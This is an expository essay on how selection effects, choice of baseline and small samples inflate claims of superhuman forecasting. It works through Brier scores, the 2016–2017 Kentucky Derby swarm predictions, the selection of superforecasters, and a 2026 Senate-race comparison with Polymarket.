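# Selection Effects and Cherry-Picking in Claims of Superhuman Forecasting

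## How forecasts are scored and what it means to beat humans

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event, such as an election result or an interest-rate decision, by weighing evidence instead of running a fixed statistical model. Its modern study began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts to see which came true. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the experts did little better than chance, but Tetlock later found a small group of people with real skill and called them superforecasters. People have since claimed equal or greater skill for companies, online crowds and AI systems.

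One such claim came from Unanimous A.I., a Silicon Valley start-up, which announced in *Swarm A.I. Correctly Predicts the Kentucky Derby* (2016) that a group of volunteers on its platform had picked the first four horses of the race in order, a bet that paid 540 to 1. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The same summer, Scott Alexander's post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, relayed a start-up founder's account of an AI that had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of events.

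A reported forecasting success should be judged against its denominator, the total number of predictions, forecasters or analyses from which it was drawn. Unanimous A.I. had made other predictions before the Derby, many systems compete on the institute's leaderboard, and nobody knows how many people have run a program on a prediction market with a small stake. Most of the problems with claims of superhuman forecasting involve the denominator, but what counts as a success depends on how the forecasts are scored.

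### Questions, resolutions and the Brier score

A forecasting question asks about a future event precisely enough that people can later agree on the answer. Once the outcome is known, the question "resolves" and the forecasts can be scored. For example, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from people and from bots (automated forecasters, usually a language model with search tools), asked in early 2026 whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. The question resolved yes. Some questions never resolve. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the season that its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers.

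A forecaster answers with a probability, and the usual way to score it is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

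Because the Brier score squares the error, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose the true chance is 80% and she knows it. Reporting 0.8 gives her an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, where lower is better. Reporting 1 gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 whatever happens. Any number other than 0.8 gives a worse score on average, and statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The obvious simpler rules, such as the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, lack it. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a forecaster who wants to minimize that distance should report 100% whenever she believes the chance is above 50%. The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability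 the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, and the penalty for complete certainty about something false is infinite.

Brier scores are hard for most readers to interpret, so ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running comparison of AI and human forecasters, now leads with a rescaled version called the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In October 2026 Harford put the typical superforecaster at 68.9, the best specialized AI systems at 68.8 and the ordinary human forecast at 62.8. Someone would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not, so the index is not the percentage of answers that were right. The three figures correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.097, 0.097 and 0.138.

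### Why scores from different questions do not compare

All these averages depend on which questions were asked. Suppose a forecaster knows only an event's base rate *b*, the share of similar events that happen, and always reports *b* as her forecast. She scores (1 − *b*)² if the event happens, which has probability *b*, and *b*² if it doesn't, so her expected score is *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Her score looks about five times better on the rare events, even though she knew only the base rate in both cases. So if a company reports a Brier score of 0.05 for its bot and 0.15 for humans who answered different questions, the comparison doesn't show which of them forecasts better.

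Mixing easy and hard questions in one test does not fix this. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare-event questions. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better, although many clients would pay more for the first forecaster's skill.

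Other common measures can also mislead. The share of questions a forecaster "gets right" depends wholly on how hard the questions are; as Astral Codex Ten notes, even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive on questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Useful forecasts can score badly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is badly calibrated on this small set, because 20% of the front-runners won, not 10%. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the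 first, but a reader could easily miss such a small gap.

The clean way to compare forecasters is to have them all answer the same questions at the same time. Otherwise, researchers must estimate how hard each question was and adjust for it. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) explains that ForecastBench uses this adjustment because the newer AI models and the superforecasters had answered entirely different questions.

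### Better than which humans?

"Superhuman" and "human-level" can refer to at least five different opponents. They form a rough ladder.

- The median member of the public, meaning the middle forecast from a group of ordinary people. AI passed this rung some time ago. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the public's median had dropped from second place on their leaderboard to 22nd within a year.
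- The crowd median on a forecasting platform. The people there have chosen to forecast, and their individual errors partly cancel, so the middle forecast beats most of those who contribute to it. The version that Metaculus publishes, which gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.
- The best individuals, such as single superforecasters or the "Pros" whom Metaculus selects and pays for their strong records. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, judged them close a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with an AI forecasting company.
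- A team of superforecasters who share evidence, argue and update. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast* (2026), points to randomized trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the point.
- The market price, the probability implied by trading. It is a hard opponent because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by correcting it. On interest-rate decisions AI systems have matched the market without beating it, according to Harford.

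This order is not fixed. Good Judgment maintains that its superforecasters beat the market on US Federal Reserve decisions. A good crowd can also beat a thinly traded market. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (FutureSearch, 2024) cites a comparison in which Metaculus' forecasts clearly beat those of the market site Manifold on the same questions.

FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, proposed reserving "superhuman" for a system that consistently beats the crowd forecast on many randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform. A reader objected that the crowd forecast is already superhuman, so this bar is unfairly high. The company replied that a few especially keen and able people forecast at about that level. Both points are fair, because a system that beats the crowd median has done better than nearly everyone who has ever tried forecasting but may still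 lose to a handful of people.

Claims tend to grow stronger as they are repeated, mainly because the wording of a headline does not specify which human baseline was used. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh et al., 2024) used Manifold prices on questions due to resolve within two weeks. FutureSearch pointed out that many of these prices probably came from markets with little trading. "Superforecaster" is also ambiguous. The word describes a person, but the Forecasting Research Institute uses the median of many superforecasters' answers, which is stronger than a typical superforecaster. Good Judgment complains that these people worked largely alone and with minimal updating, which makes the median weaker than a real team. In November 2026 Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance", based partly on comparison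 with that median. He may be right about the best individuals, but that comparison does not settle whether AI forecasters match the best teams.

Readers can also underrate a result. When Halawi and colleagues published *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* in 2024, one blog reader dismissed it, saying that humans are terrible at forecasting anyway. The paper compared its system with the crowd, which scored better, with 0.149 to the system's 0.179 (lower is better).

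A single tournament can support opposite headlines. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus found no significant difference between a team of ten bots and a team of ten Pros, but when forecasters were ranked individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that only four of the ten Pros did so in the summer season.

### How large a gap luck can produce

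When the opponent is clear and both sides answered the same questions, the natural comparison is the paired difference, the gap between two forecasters' scores on the same question. Suppose Ann forecasts 0.8 and Ben forecasts 0.7. If the event happens, Ann scores 0.04 and Ben 0.09, so Ann leads by 0.05. If they give the same forecasts on another question and the event does not happen, Ann scores 0.64 and Ben 0.49, so Ann trails by 0.15. The surprising outcome worsens both scores, and subtraction removes the part of that increase they share.

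Suppose Ann and Ben now answer 100 questions. Ann is ahead by 0.02 on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.15. The standard error measures how far the average would typically vary if they repeated the contest on fresh questions. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, or 0.15 / √100 = 0.015. About two standard errors on either side of the average give a 95% confidence interval, here from −0.01 to 0.05. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true gap. This one contains zero, so Ann may be no better than Ben. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up about 18 times in 100, so the p-value is 0.18. With 400 questions and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error would halve, the interval would run from 0.005 to 0.035, and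 luck would be a poor explanation for Ann's lead.

The spring contest between Pros and bots shows the same arithmetic with real data. On a question that resolves yes, Metaculus's head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. Bots at 0.7 against Pros at 0.8 would lose about 13 points. Over 99 questions the bots lost by an average of only 1.25 points, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points and a standard deviation of about 18, so the average gap was much smaller than the variation between questions. A one-sided test of whether the Pros were ahead gave a p-value of 0.247, which means equally good teams would produce a Pro lead at least this large about one time in four.

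Metaculus warned its readers not to mistake this for a tie, and the warning applies widely. The interval is compatible with Pros being nearly five points better and with bots being more than two points better. Parity is a stronger claim than "no significant difference" because it requires showing that the gap is smaller than a stated margin, and that margin must be small enough to be informative. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues claimed that a "silicon crowd" of language models rivaled a human crowd. They allowed a margin of 0.081 on 31 questions, on which the human crowd scored 0.19. FutureSearch noticed that a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 and also count as the crowd's equal by this standard.

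The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but they often are not. Paleka and colleagues point out that the result of the 2024 US presidential election affected many questions about 2025. A hundred questions that depend on one election carry much less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the formula gives a standard error that is too small.

### Selection and the denominator

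A p-value describes one comparison that somebody chose in advance. It loses that meaning when somebody picks the comparison afterward because it looked good.

If 1,024 people each call ten fair coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. Viewed alone, that person's record is astonishing, with a p-value below 0.001. Anyone who knows about the other 1,023 will expect the same person to get about five of the next ten right. The record is genuine, and it misleads only because of how the person came to our attention. This is a selection effect, which occurs when the results we see were picked, by someone or by circumstance, in a way related to success.

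Luck partly determines rankings on forecasting leaderboards. Metaculus ranked 173 bots that spring and cautioned that the more individuals it compares, the more likely it is that luck puts one of them in the wrong place. It ranks bots by the sum of their scores, so a short lucky run is not enough to place highly. Two bots had average scores good enough for the top five, but they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions and finished 41st and 21st. For the contest with the Pros, Metaculus also picked the bot team using one set of questions and scored it on another, so that luck on the first set would not inflate the team's score.

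The denominator can also be the number of analyses run. After the season, Metaculus asked bot makers how they had built their systems, then tested 33 features for a link with performance. Four had p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results in 33 tests, and after adjusting for the number of tests, Metaculus found none of the four significant.

Cherry-picking in the strict sense is deliberate. A tipster deletes the misses and advertises the hits, or a company runs twenty versions of a test and publishes the best. Most selection needs no such intent. Reporters write about the trader who made a fortune because the ones who lost their stake are not news. Losing sight of failures in this way is called survivorship bias, and it can affect the test questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues describe how this happens when researchers use old news articles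 to write questions about the past. A company that shut down early in 2025 gets little coverage afterward, so researchers will write few questions about its later revenue, though a forecaster in 2024 might well have faced one.

Suppose a set of questions all depend on the same election, which either of two candidates is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler who gives one candidate a 100% chance scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which is twice as bad. But if several gamblers enter and some back each candidate, at least one will finish first with a perfect score. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to doing roughly this, choosing answers to maximize the chance of first place rather than the accuracy of each one, which the contest's rules allowed. The developers of an AI system can produce the same kind of winner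 unintentionally by trying many versions and keeping whichever scores best.

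## The human swarm that called the 2016 Kentucky Derby

Unanimous A.I. became known for predicting a single horse race, the 2016 Kentucky Derby. Louis Rosenberg founded the company in 2014 to find out whether people could "swarm" like bees, whose scouts promote rival nest sites until the colony settles on one. Unlike today's AI forecasters, its platform, UNU, relied on people to make the forecasts and used software to combine their competing opinions into one answer.

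Finley (2017), a racing journalist who took part in one swarm, describes how it works. Everyone logs on at the same time and sees a question with a handful of possible answers. Each person controls a magnet that pulls a shared puck toward an answer. The closer the magnet is to the puck, the harder it pulls, so members can show how sure they are. They can also change sides, perhaps pulling toward a second choice to keep the group from picking a horse they dislike. The group has a minute to agree, and if it can't, a "Brain Freeze" sign appears, according to BizTech's *Kentucky Derby 2017* (2017). Unlike people whose separate answers are combined into a median, swarm members react to each other as they answer. They can therefore share good information or follow someone who is confident but wrong.

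In the spring of 2016 Hope Reese, a reporter at the technology site TechRepublic, challenged the company to predict the Derby's superfecta, the first four horses in exact order. The company recruited 20 volunteers, mostly through an online ad. They took ten minutes to cut the field of 20 horses to four and rank them. A week later, after the organizers had assigned the starting gates, the group met for another ten minutes and replaced one of the four. Reese published the group's prediction the day before the race: Nyquist, Exaggerator, Gun Runner, Mohaymen. The horses finished in that order, and a $1 bet returned $542.10.

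The prediction was genuine and public. Unanimous A.I.'s *Swarm Intelligence Nails Kentucky Derby Superfecta, turns $20 into $11,000* (2016) reports that the staff won two bets, $20 on the superfecta and $20 on the first three horses in order.

### How the company and the press told it

The company's account called the superfecta a "fiendishly difficult task" that had defeated every expert at Churchill Downs, the racetrack that hosts the Derby. Emerj's *"Swarm Intelligence" Correctly Predicted a Superfecta* reports that there were five experts and that one of them had named the winner. Their failure to name the first four horses in order is almost no evidence about their skill. Even if each expert had a 1-in-100 chance of a perfect superfecta, which would make them extraordinary, all five would miss about 95% of the time.

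In the press release, Rosenberg also calculated an IQ for the swarm. The swarm had put 100% of its four horses in the right finishing position, while its members had scored 23% in individual surveys. He divided the first figure by the second to get 435%, then multiplied that by an average IQ of 104 to get 452, which he called "a pretty fun way to look at it". The 100% comes from four horses in one race. If only one of the four had been in the right place, the same formula would have given 25/23, or about 109%, and an IQ of 113.

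Unanimous A.I. also reported that a simple vote, based on the members' surveys, would have picked only one correct horse, Nyquist. That suggests the pulling and pushing improved the picks. But the group had revised its picks after the gate assignments, and the company didn't state in either of its announcements whether the members filled in their surveys before or after that revision.

Reporters mostly repeated the story. Emerj wrote that the technology might "neutralize experts' importance" and misprinted the return on a $100 bet as $540,000 instead of $54,000. A year later, Inverse (2017) listed the company's successes, including the Super Bowl, the Oscars and the World Series, but mentioned no failures.

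### The favorites, in order

The day after the announcement, several commenters under *Swarm AI Correctly Predicts Kentucky Derby Superfecta, Turns $20 Into $11,000* (2016), on the technology news site Slashdot, pointed out that the swarm's four horses were the betting favorites. The official race chart, which Eclipse Thoroughbred Partners (2016) reproduces, confirms this. When the race started, Nyquist was at 2.30 to 1, Exaggerator at 5.10, Gun Runner at 10.30 and Mohaymen at 11.80. The fifth favorite, Mor Spirit, was at 12.80 and finished tenth.

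A bettor who waited until the start and backed the four favorites in order would have won the same $542.10. The swarm had to commit earlier, which made its task slightly harder. The day before the race, Fortune (2016) listed Nyquist at 3 to 1, Exaggerator at 8 to 1, and Mohaymen, Gun Runner and Creator tied at 10 to 1. Three tied horses can fill third and fourth place in six orders, so someone who knew nothing about racing could have bet $1 on each order, spending $6 to collect $542.10.

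Why would such an obvious pick pay so much? American racetracks use pool betting, in which all the money bet on the superfecta goes into one pool, the track takes its cut, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest. Nobody sets the odds in advance. If *t* is the track's cut and *s* is the share of the pool that people bet on the winning combination, each winning dollar receives

payout = (1 − *t*) / *s*

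and therefore *s* = (1 − *t*) / payout. The cut, known as the takeout, was 22% on bets of this type at Churchill Downs, according to Hegarty (2017), in *Keeneland takeout hike gets rise out of players*. That makes *s* equal to 0.78 / 542.10, or about 1 in 695. If people spread their money roughly in line with what they think will happen, this share approximates the public's own probability for the result.

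If all 20 horses had been equally good, there would have been 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 equally likely orders for the first four finishers. The public considered the actual order about 167 times likelier than equal odds would imply. The pool was $10.9 million, so the equivalent of roughly 15,700 one-dollar tickets won, including 20 held by Unanimous A.I.

The odds on the winner alone give a second estimate. After removing the track's cut, they imply a 24.8% chance for Nyquist. Excluding Nyquist, Exaggerator had a 17.9% chance of beating the remaining horses, and repeating the step for Gun Runner and Mohaymen gives 11.8% each. The product is about 1 in 1,600, which suggests that superfecta bettors bet too heavily on the obvious combination. By either estimate, the swarm correctly picked an unlikely result, but betting on the favorites in order loses money on average. Each dollar returns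 78 cents if the chance is 1 in 695 and about 34 cents if it is 1 in 1,600.

Before the 2017 race, Finley warned his readers that the 2016 Derby had been "exceptionally formful", meaning that it went as expected. He added that the system could not find long shots and would have had no chance in the years when one won. Such years are common, and in most Derbies of that decade the superfecta paid more than $10,000.

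### How many long shots the company had tried

A 540-to-1 success is also less impressive when it is one of many attempts. If each attempt has a 1-in-541 chance and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one hit in *n* attempts is 1 − (540/541)ⁿ, which is about 2% for 12 attempts, 17% for 100 and 50% for 375.

The company's announcement does not give enough information to determine *n*. It said that its researchers "regularly convene swarms" on high-profile events, and it named successes on the Oscars, college football and ice hockey's Stanley Cup, which still had a month to run. It gave no total and mentioned no failures, though there had been some. Emerj reports that a swarm expected the New England Patriots to reach that year's Super Bowl, which they did not. BizTech reports that Terry Collins, a CNET reporter who had joined several swarms, said the company's other predictions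 came "sometimes with mixed results".

The nearest thing to a count is Finley's remark that the company had run "hundreds of swarms" by May 2017. Most of those questions must have been much easier than a superfecta, but some were long shots. Finley reports that the swarm correctly named the Stanley Cup winner, the losing finalist and the number of games in the final. A correct answer to any such question would have made a good press release. *n* is therefore between one and several hundred, and the published record does not narrow it down.

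Other companies' forecasts belong in the denominator too. Microsoft's Bing Predicts also forecast the 2016 Derby and got only Nyquist right. Two years later, a Vermont start-up that had launched its racing product the month before announced in AI Certain's *Tech Startup Correctly Predicts Kentucky Derby Exacta* that its neural network had picked the first two horses. Start-ups whose first Derby picks lose have no reason to announce them.

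Even if the Derby pick was the swarm's only attempt, a single hit is weak evidence for a modest skill. Suppose swarming doubled a bettor's chance of a perfect superfecta, from 1 in 695 to 2 in 695. A hit should then double the odds a reader gives to the idea that swarming works, moving someone who started at 1 in 20 to roughly 1 in 10. A hit would be stronger evidence for a larger effect, such as a tenfold one, but at the 2016 payout a tenfold advantage would have returned nearly $8 for every dollar bet, and it would have shown up over a season of ordinary races.

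### The 2017 repeat

The 2016 result led Churchill Downs to make the company its partner for the next Derby, with racing experts replacing the volunteers. Finley reports 23 experts, while BizTech reports 17 participants, 12 of them experts. According to PRWeb's *Kentucky Derby Introduces a Modern Twist* (2017), the public could buy into a $10,000 pool of bets that Ed DeRosa, a handicapper at the track, would build around the swarm's picks. Reese told a Louisville radio station that she expected the swarm to be more accurate than any one of its experts (Burton, *Pick 4*).

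The swarm picked four horses, and none of them finished where it had placed them.

| Horse | Odds at the start | Place in the betting | Swarm's pick | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Dreaming | 4.70 to 1 | 1st | 4th | 1st |
| Irish War Cry | 4.80 to 1 | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
| Classic Empire | 6.80 to 1 | 3rd | 1st | 4th |
| McCraken | 6.90 to 1 | 4th | 2nd | 8th |

The swarm had again chosen the public's four favorites, but in a different order. A bet on them in order of their odds would also have lost, though it would have had the right winner.

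Morris (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Fails on Kentucky Derby Predictions*, called the result a failure. The company's review, *Swarming the Kentucky Derby*, subtitled "Good Guidance, But No Superfecta", defended the result in several ways, each using a looser standard than the one from 2016.

One change was the scoring method. In 2016 the company had counted only horses picked in their exact finishing position. By that measure the 2017 swarm scored zero, and the formula that had produced an IQ of 452 would have given it an IQ of 0. The review counted any picked horse that finished in the top four, which gave the swarm 2.0 and its experts an average of 1.6. Picking the four favorites by the starting odds would also have scored 2.0. Since each expert's score had to be a whole number, an average of 1.6 means that at least one expert did as well as the swarm.

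The company also wrote that its guidance had "surfaced 4 out of the top 5 horses", and Sports Illustrated's *Kentucky Derby introduces artificial intelligence to predict race outcome* (2017) repeated this as a success. The guidance ranked 11 horses, which Slashdot's *Swarm AI Spectacularly Fails To Predict Kentucky Derby Winners A Second Time* (2017) lists with their finishing places. A random pick of 11 from the field of 20 would include at least four of the top five about 22% of the time.

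According to the review, DeRosa's pool would have won if Lookin At Lee and Battle of Midway, who finished second and third, had swapped places. But no expert in the swarm had put Lookin At Lee, a 33-to-1 outsider, in the top five, so the bets that covered him must have come from DeRosa's strategy. The pool could also have covered up to 10,000 different finishing orders if all $10,000 had gone on $1 superfectas. Any finishing order of four horses differs from six others by a single swap, so counting a one-swap miss as nearly right gives each bet seven ways to look good instead of one.

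Finally, the company said that the task had become much harder, "with the final odds being 76,000 to 1". The winning combination paid $75,974.50 on a $1 bet because two outsiders finished second and third, but the swarm had not picked that combination. The same calculation from the win odds that gave 1 in 1,600 for the swarm's 2016 pick gives about 1 in 2,000 for its 2017 pick. The swarm had bet on much the same kind of outcome in both years, but in 2017 the favorites did not finish as it had predicted.

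BizTech's report also includes the swarm's probabilities, so the swarm can be scored like other forecasters. It gave Classic Empire and McCraken each an 85% chance of finishing in the top four, Irish War Cry 75% and Always Dreaming 65%. Two of the four did, for a Brier score of 0.36. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is better. Four horses in one race are too few to prove that the swarm was overconfident, but the Brier score is a fairer test than the superfecta because it gives partial credit.

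The standard for success had already dropped once, at the Preakness Stakes two weeks after the 2016 Derby. Reese's own swarm found the field too even for a superfecta pick, so TechRepublic instead recommended four bets, each naming three horses to take the first three places in any order. Together the bets covered 24 possible finishes. One of them came in, and a bettor would have roughly doubled the stake. Declining to make a confident pick was sensible, and TechRepublic published the bets in advance. Still, Unanimous A.I.'s *UNU wins again* (2016) presented the result as a second victory, though it was a much easier one.

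### The company's better evidence

Rosenberg told Finley that over the long run a swarm will outperform the individuals who compose it, usually beating at least 90% of them. He did not claim that swarms would hit superfectas repeatedly. His claim doesn't depend on the Derby, and the company had other figures to support it. Finley reports that a swarm got 68% of Las Vegas bookmakers' wagers on the 2017 Super Bowl right, while 469 people whom the company polled individually got 47%. According to the 2016 press release, the swarm was right on 70% of college bowl games "against the spread", meaning after the handicap that bookmakers set to make each game close to a coin flip.

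The bowl-game figure is stronger evidence than the Super Bowl figure because it compares the swarm with a betting line rather than a sample of fans. How much it shows depends on the number of games, which the release omits. Coin flips would get at least 7 out of 10 games right 17% of the time, but at least 28 out of 40 less than 1% of the time. The Super Bowl figure has the same problem, and its comparison is also easier to win, since even the median of a crowd's forecasts beats most of its members. To show that the magnets and the puck help, a test has to compare the swarm with a simple average of the same people's forecasts, on many questions chosen in advance.

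The company's researchers moved toward controlled tests. In a 2019 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, written with Stanford radiologists, small groups of doctors using the system diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays more accurately than the doctors did alone. Rosenberg was a co-author, so the result was not independent of the company, and reading an X-ray is a different task from forecasting. But each X-ray had an answer the researchers could check, and they counted wrong diagnoses as well as correct ones.

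## Superforecasters: people chosen for past success

The Good Judgment Project picked people for their good results and then kept scoring them, whereas Unanimous A.I. publicized its swarm's best result and kept no public count of the others. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the project at the University of Pennsylvania. It was one of five university-based teams in a forecasting tournament opened in September 2011 by IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services. IARPA posed roughly 100 to 150 questions about world events each year, and thousands of volunteers answered them for the project, updating their probabilities as the news changed.

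After the first year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, about 60 people, named them superforecasters and put them in elite teams of about a dozen. It promoted new top scorers after later seasons too. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, sells forecasts by people from this group and by later recruits with similar records.

### Why a group of winners includes luck

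A forecaster's score for a year reflects both skill and luck, and the top scorers have usually had more of both than average. Only skill carries over to the next year, so their next scores will on average be closer to everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 400 people forecast for a year. Half are skilled, with a long-run Brier score of 0.16, and half are ordinary, with 0.20. Each year, luck improves or worsens each person's score by 0.02, with equal probability. About 100 people finish the first year with the best score, 0.14, and all of them are both skilled and lucky. The next year, about half of them are lucky again and score 0.14, while the rest score 0.18, for an average of 0.16. The average of all 400 people is 0.18 in both years, so the winners' lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02, though nobody's skill has changed.

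The share of the lead that survives depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from skill:

*r* = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Here both variances are 0.02², so *r* is 0.5 and the winners keep half of their lead. If luck is independent from year to year, *r* is also the correlation between people's scores in one year and the next. For people calling coin flips, *r* is 0 and the champion's lead vanishes.

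### The years after selection

In a 2015 paper, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported that the superforecasters had stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions, and as a group had extended their lead over the other forecasters. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that individual scores had a year-to-year correlation of about 0.65, and that about 70% of superforecasters remained in the top 2% from one year to the next.

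Selection alone would not produce both of those figures. If scores follow a bell curve, forecasters in the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the year they are selected. With a correlation of 0.65, they would average about 1.6 above it the next year, and only about 27% of them would make the top 2% again. The actual share was far higher, probably because the project put the winners on teams with other excellent forecasters, who shared evidence and criticized one another's reasoning.

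In its first year the project had also randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work alone or in teams, and the teams were about 23% more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner wrote that people who became superforecasters and joined an elite team were about 50% more accurate the next year. Since the winners moved into those teams together, their later scores combine their own ability with the effect of the teams. The 2015 paper concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", which strengthens Good Judgment's complaint that ForecastBench's panel worked largely alone.

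*Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, used the project's data to compare prediction markets with polls in which team members stated probabilities directly. Small elite crowds beat larger ordinary ones under both systems, so the gain from selection does not depend on one way of collecting forecasts. The two systems were statistically tied.

Whatever the mix of causes, the claim that this group would forecast well passed a fair test, because the project chose the people by their results on one year's questions and then scored them on questions nobody had yet seen. Metaculus later did much the same with its bot team.

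### The claim about intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. The claim seems to have first appeared in a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius. He credited the figure to a participant in the project, who compared its top forecasters with the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The column included no scores.

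Data that outsiders could examine appeared in 2015, when Goldstein and colleagues analyzed forecasts from the intelligence community's own prediction market, where analysts with security clearances traded on the same questions. The project's best method of combining forecasts beat that market by about the advertised margin. That method took recent forecasts from many of the project's volunteers, not just superforecasters, gave more weight to those with strong records, and pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 1 to correct for the caution that averaging introduces.

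Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that the popular version was misleading. They found that much of the gap between the project's volunteers and the analysts could come from how each side combined its forecasts. The analysts' market seems to have had little trading, and weighted polls tend to beat such markets whoever is forecasting. A market made up of the volunteers performed about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

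The 30% figure comes from comparing a crowd and its algorithm with a thinly traded market, and nobody has published a comparison of individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The result is still good after Leech and Yagudin's objections, because volunteers using public information matched people who could read secret reports. Picking the best of several combining methods also slightly overstates its accuracy, just as picking the best of several forecasters does.

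The Forecasting Research Institute later tested superforecasters and specialists under the same rules in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 participants forecast and argued about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were well ahead of educated members of the public. With 38 questions, the test could have missed a modest difference between the two groups, but it was less likely to miss a 30% advantage.

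The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had earned their title on geopolitical questions, and their skill there did not keep them from misjudging a field that was changing unusually fast.

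### Sixteen Senate races

Good Judgment now compares its forecasters with prediction markets. On November 4, 2026, the day after the US midterm elections, the company published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). For 16 races, its data team compared the superforecasters' probabilities from the day before the vote with that day's prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101.

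Those figures were based on the Democrat, Mary Peltola, winning in Alaska, where officials were still counting votes. If the Republican, Dan Sullivan, had held the seat, the scores would have been 0.108 and 0.130. The Associated Press called the race for Peltola on November 17 (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), so the original figures, which have the smaller gap, apply.

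An average gap of 0.015 over 16 races adds up to 0.24 in squared error, and the table shows where most of it came from. Alaska's probabilities can be calculated from the company's two sets of averages. A forecaster who gives Peltola a chance *p* of winning scores (1 − *p*)² if she wins and *p*² if she loses, so the score is 2*p* − 1 higher if she loses. The superforecasters' total would have been about 0.35 higher if she had lost, so their *p* was about 68%.

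| Race | Superforecasters' chance for the Democrat | Polymarket's chance | Superforecasters' lead in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |
| Alaska | about 68% | about 73% | about −0.03 |

The Democrat won all six. The first five races add up to 0.25, slightly more than the entire lead, so the other 11 together slightly favored Polymarket. Iowa accounted for about 40% of the lead and was the only race where the two sources favored different candidates. If Iowa and South Carolina had gone the other way, the lead would have disappeared.

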